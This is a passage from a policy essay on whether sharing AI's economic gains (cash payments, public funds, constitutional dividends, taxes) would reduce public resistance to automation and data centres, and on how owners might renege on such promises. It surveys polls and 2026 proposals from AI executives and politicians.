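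Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings about automation. This made them less worried and moved their policy demands in opposite directions, depending on their prior beliefs. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had British adults use generative AI. The participants came to like it more and felt no greater risk to themselves, yet became more supportive of progressive social policy. So people may want redistribution without being hostile to AI, in which case granting it might not change their view of AI.

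Survey answers are also a poor guide to behavior. About 43% of Battiston and colleagues' respondents said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did.

### Whether money changes opponents' minds

All of these experiments test whether fear makes people want transfers. The bargain depends on transfers making people resist less, and there is much less evidence on that.

The most direct evidence concerns data centres. For the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), University of Virginia researchers surveyed more than 3,200 Americans in June 2026. They asked the 2,642 who did not support a data centre in their area what one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. People with household incomes above $150,000 typically wanted $50,000.

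Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, or 12% of the price of a $2 billion data centre. Support would rise to between half and three-fifths of residents, depending on whether the median price includes people who would refuse any sum. That might be enough to win a local vote. However, the question was hypothetical, and some people may have named a high price as a way of saying no.

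Removing the harm does not win everyone over either. In a poll cited in Third Way's *What's in It for Me?*, 41% of Americans would oppose data centres even if they used no water and added nothing to other customers' electricity bills, while 43% would support them. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports a survey in which concerns about local quality of life explained twice as much of people's attitudes to data centres as concerns about electricity prices did.

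Some opponents of data centres may be objecting to the whole AI industry, and a payment from the developer would not answer that objection. National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment in which people weighed the pros and cons of landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants, but their views of data centres reflected their views of the AI industry.

Workers also value more than their pay. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. They were spread fairly evenly across income groups. About a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits, and the rest mainly for purpose, company or status. Google DeepMind, an AI developer,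 employs Jacobs and supported the survey, but the finding that money may not be enough does not favour the industry.

Choosing to leave a job for a guaranteed income is also different from losing the job to a machine. Jacobs found that when people expected AI to damage work in their industry, those who valued their jobs for more than money showed the steepest rise in the belief that the political system was "rigged". He also cites earlier research in which automation increased support for right-wing anti-establishment parties even where welfare payments were available. Those payments rarely replaced a whole wage, so a larger income might still work better.

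Money can probably reduce resistance from people who mainly fear poverty, but it is less likely to satisfy those who want to keep their work or have a say over the machines. Caprettini and Voth's early finding suggests that generous poor relief may have reduced the unrest over threshing machines. Dockworkers, however, won a large pay rise in their 2025 contract and still kept the ban on fully automated terminals.

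### Who makes the owners keep paying

Owners could promise now to share their income, then stop sharing it once they needed neither workers nor voters, just as a ruling group can stop paying once the threat of revolt has passed. OpenAI has already replaced one such promise. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and promised any profit above the caps to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it abolished the caps and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company's shares. The non-profit may do better under the new arrangement if profits are modest, but it would probably receive much less if they were enormous, which was the situation the caps were meant for.

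A promise to share the returns would be harder to break if people were given shares in advance. Owners can end a voluntary payment by not making it, but they would have to take the shares away. They could do this gradually, though. If a public fund held 20 of a company's 100 shares and the company issued 100 more to its founders at a token price, the fund's stake would fall to 10%. The founders could also move the best AI system to another firm that they owned outright. Company law often forbids both, but somebody would have to notice and find a court willing to intervene.

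A public fund could monitor the companies better than millions of small shareholders could. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* points to Singapore and Abu Dhabi, whose governments receive income from assets they own as well as from taxes. But a fund protects the government's income first. A large enough fund could turn the country into a rentier state, and citizens of Abu Dhabi cannot vote their ruler out if he keeps the money.

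A constitution could require the payments. Alaska's constitution has protected the capital of the state's oil fund since 1976, and the fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the constitution protected the fund but not the dividend. A clause protecting the dividend might have prevented the cut, but judges would still have had to enforce it against the government.

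People in countries without AI companies would be in the weakest position. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped a Windfall Clause would help them, but people in these countries cannot vote where the company is based and may have no right to sue there.

Many Americans already distrust voluntary promises from the industry. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a think tank, only 15% thought a voluntary pledge on data centres was sufficient, and 61% wanted Congress to make it binding. Two-thirds wanted developers to sign agreements on benefits for the community before building.

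### What executives and politicians proposed in 2026

In the first half of 2026, several AI executives proposed ways to share the gains from AI, and some said they hoped to avoid a backlash. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* quotes a January essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged billionaires to support well-designed taxes on AI wealth. He wrote that they would otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob".

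The proposals would give people very different things:

- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favoured "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power in place of a fixed payment. This could keep its value if each person's portion grew with the total supply of computing power.
- OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, taxes on returns from AI and on automated labour, and a four-day working week. Its foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities and to test ways of sharing the gains.
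- Elon Musk called for a "universal high income" paid by the federal government. He argued that robots would produce so much that the payments would not cause inflation.
- Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, wanted the lower-earning half of Americans to pay no federal income tax, which would do nothing for someone who had lost her wage.

As Axios describes them, none of these plans would give the public a vote in an AI company, though OpenAI's fund could if it bought voting shares.

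Politicians on the left emphasised taxes and restrictions more. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for new taxes on wealth and data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction nationwide until the country had strong safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. In a June poll reported in the same article, 69% of American workers supported the least popular idea, which was to tax large companies that replaced workers with AI and use the money to help the unemployed.

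Sanders had already called for a robot tax in 2025. A critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that AI tools had been reducing inequality, because they helped the least skilled workers most in jobs such as customer support. That evidence comes from people who use AI at work, so we can't infer from it what would happen to people whose jobs AI took over completely.

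Of the tax measures in Axios' May article, only New York's tax on second homes worth more than $5 million had passed a legislature, and that tax is unrelated to AI. In California, unions said they had collected more than 1.5 million signatures to put a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth on the November ballot. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it.

In July 2025, Congress passed the closest thing in American law to universal basic capital. For each American child born from 2025 to 2028, the government pays $1,000 into an account, which is invested in funds that hold American shares. At a return of 7% a year, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Families and others can add up to $5,000 a year, so children with richer parents will probably own far more.
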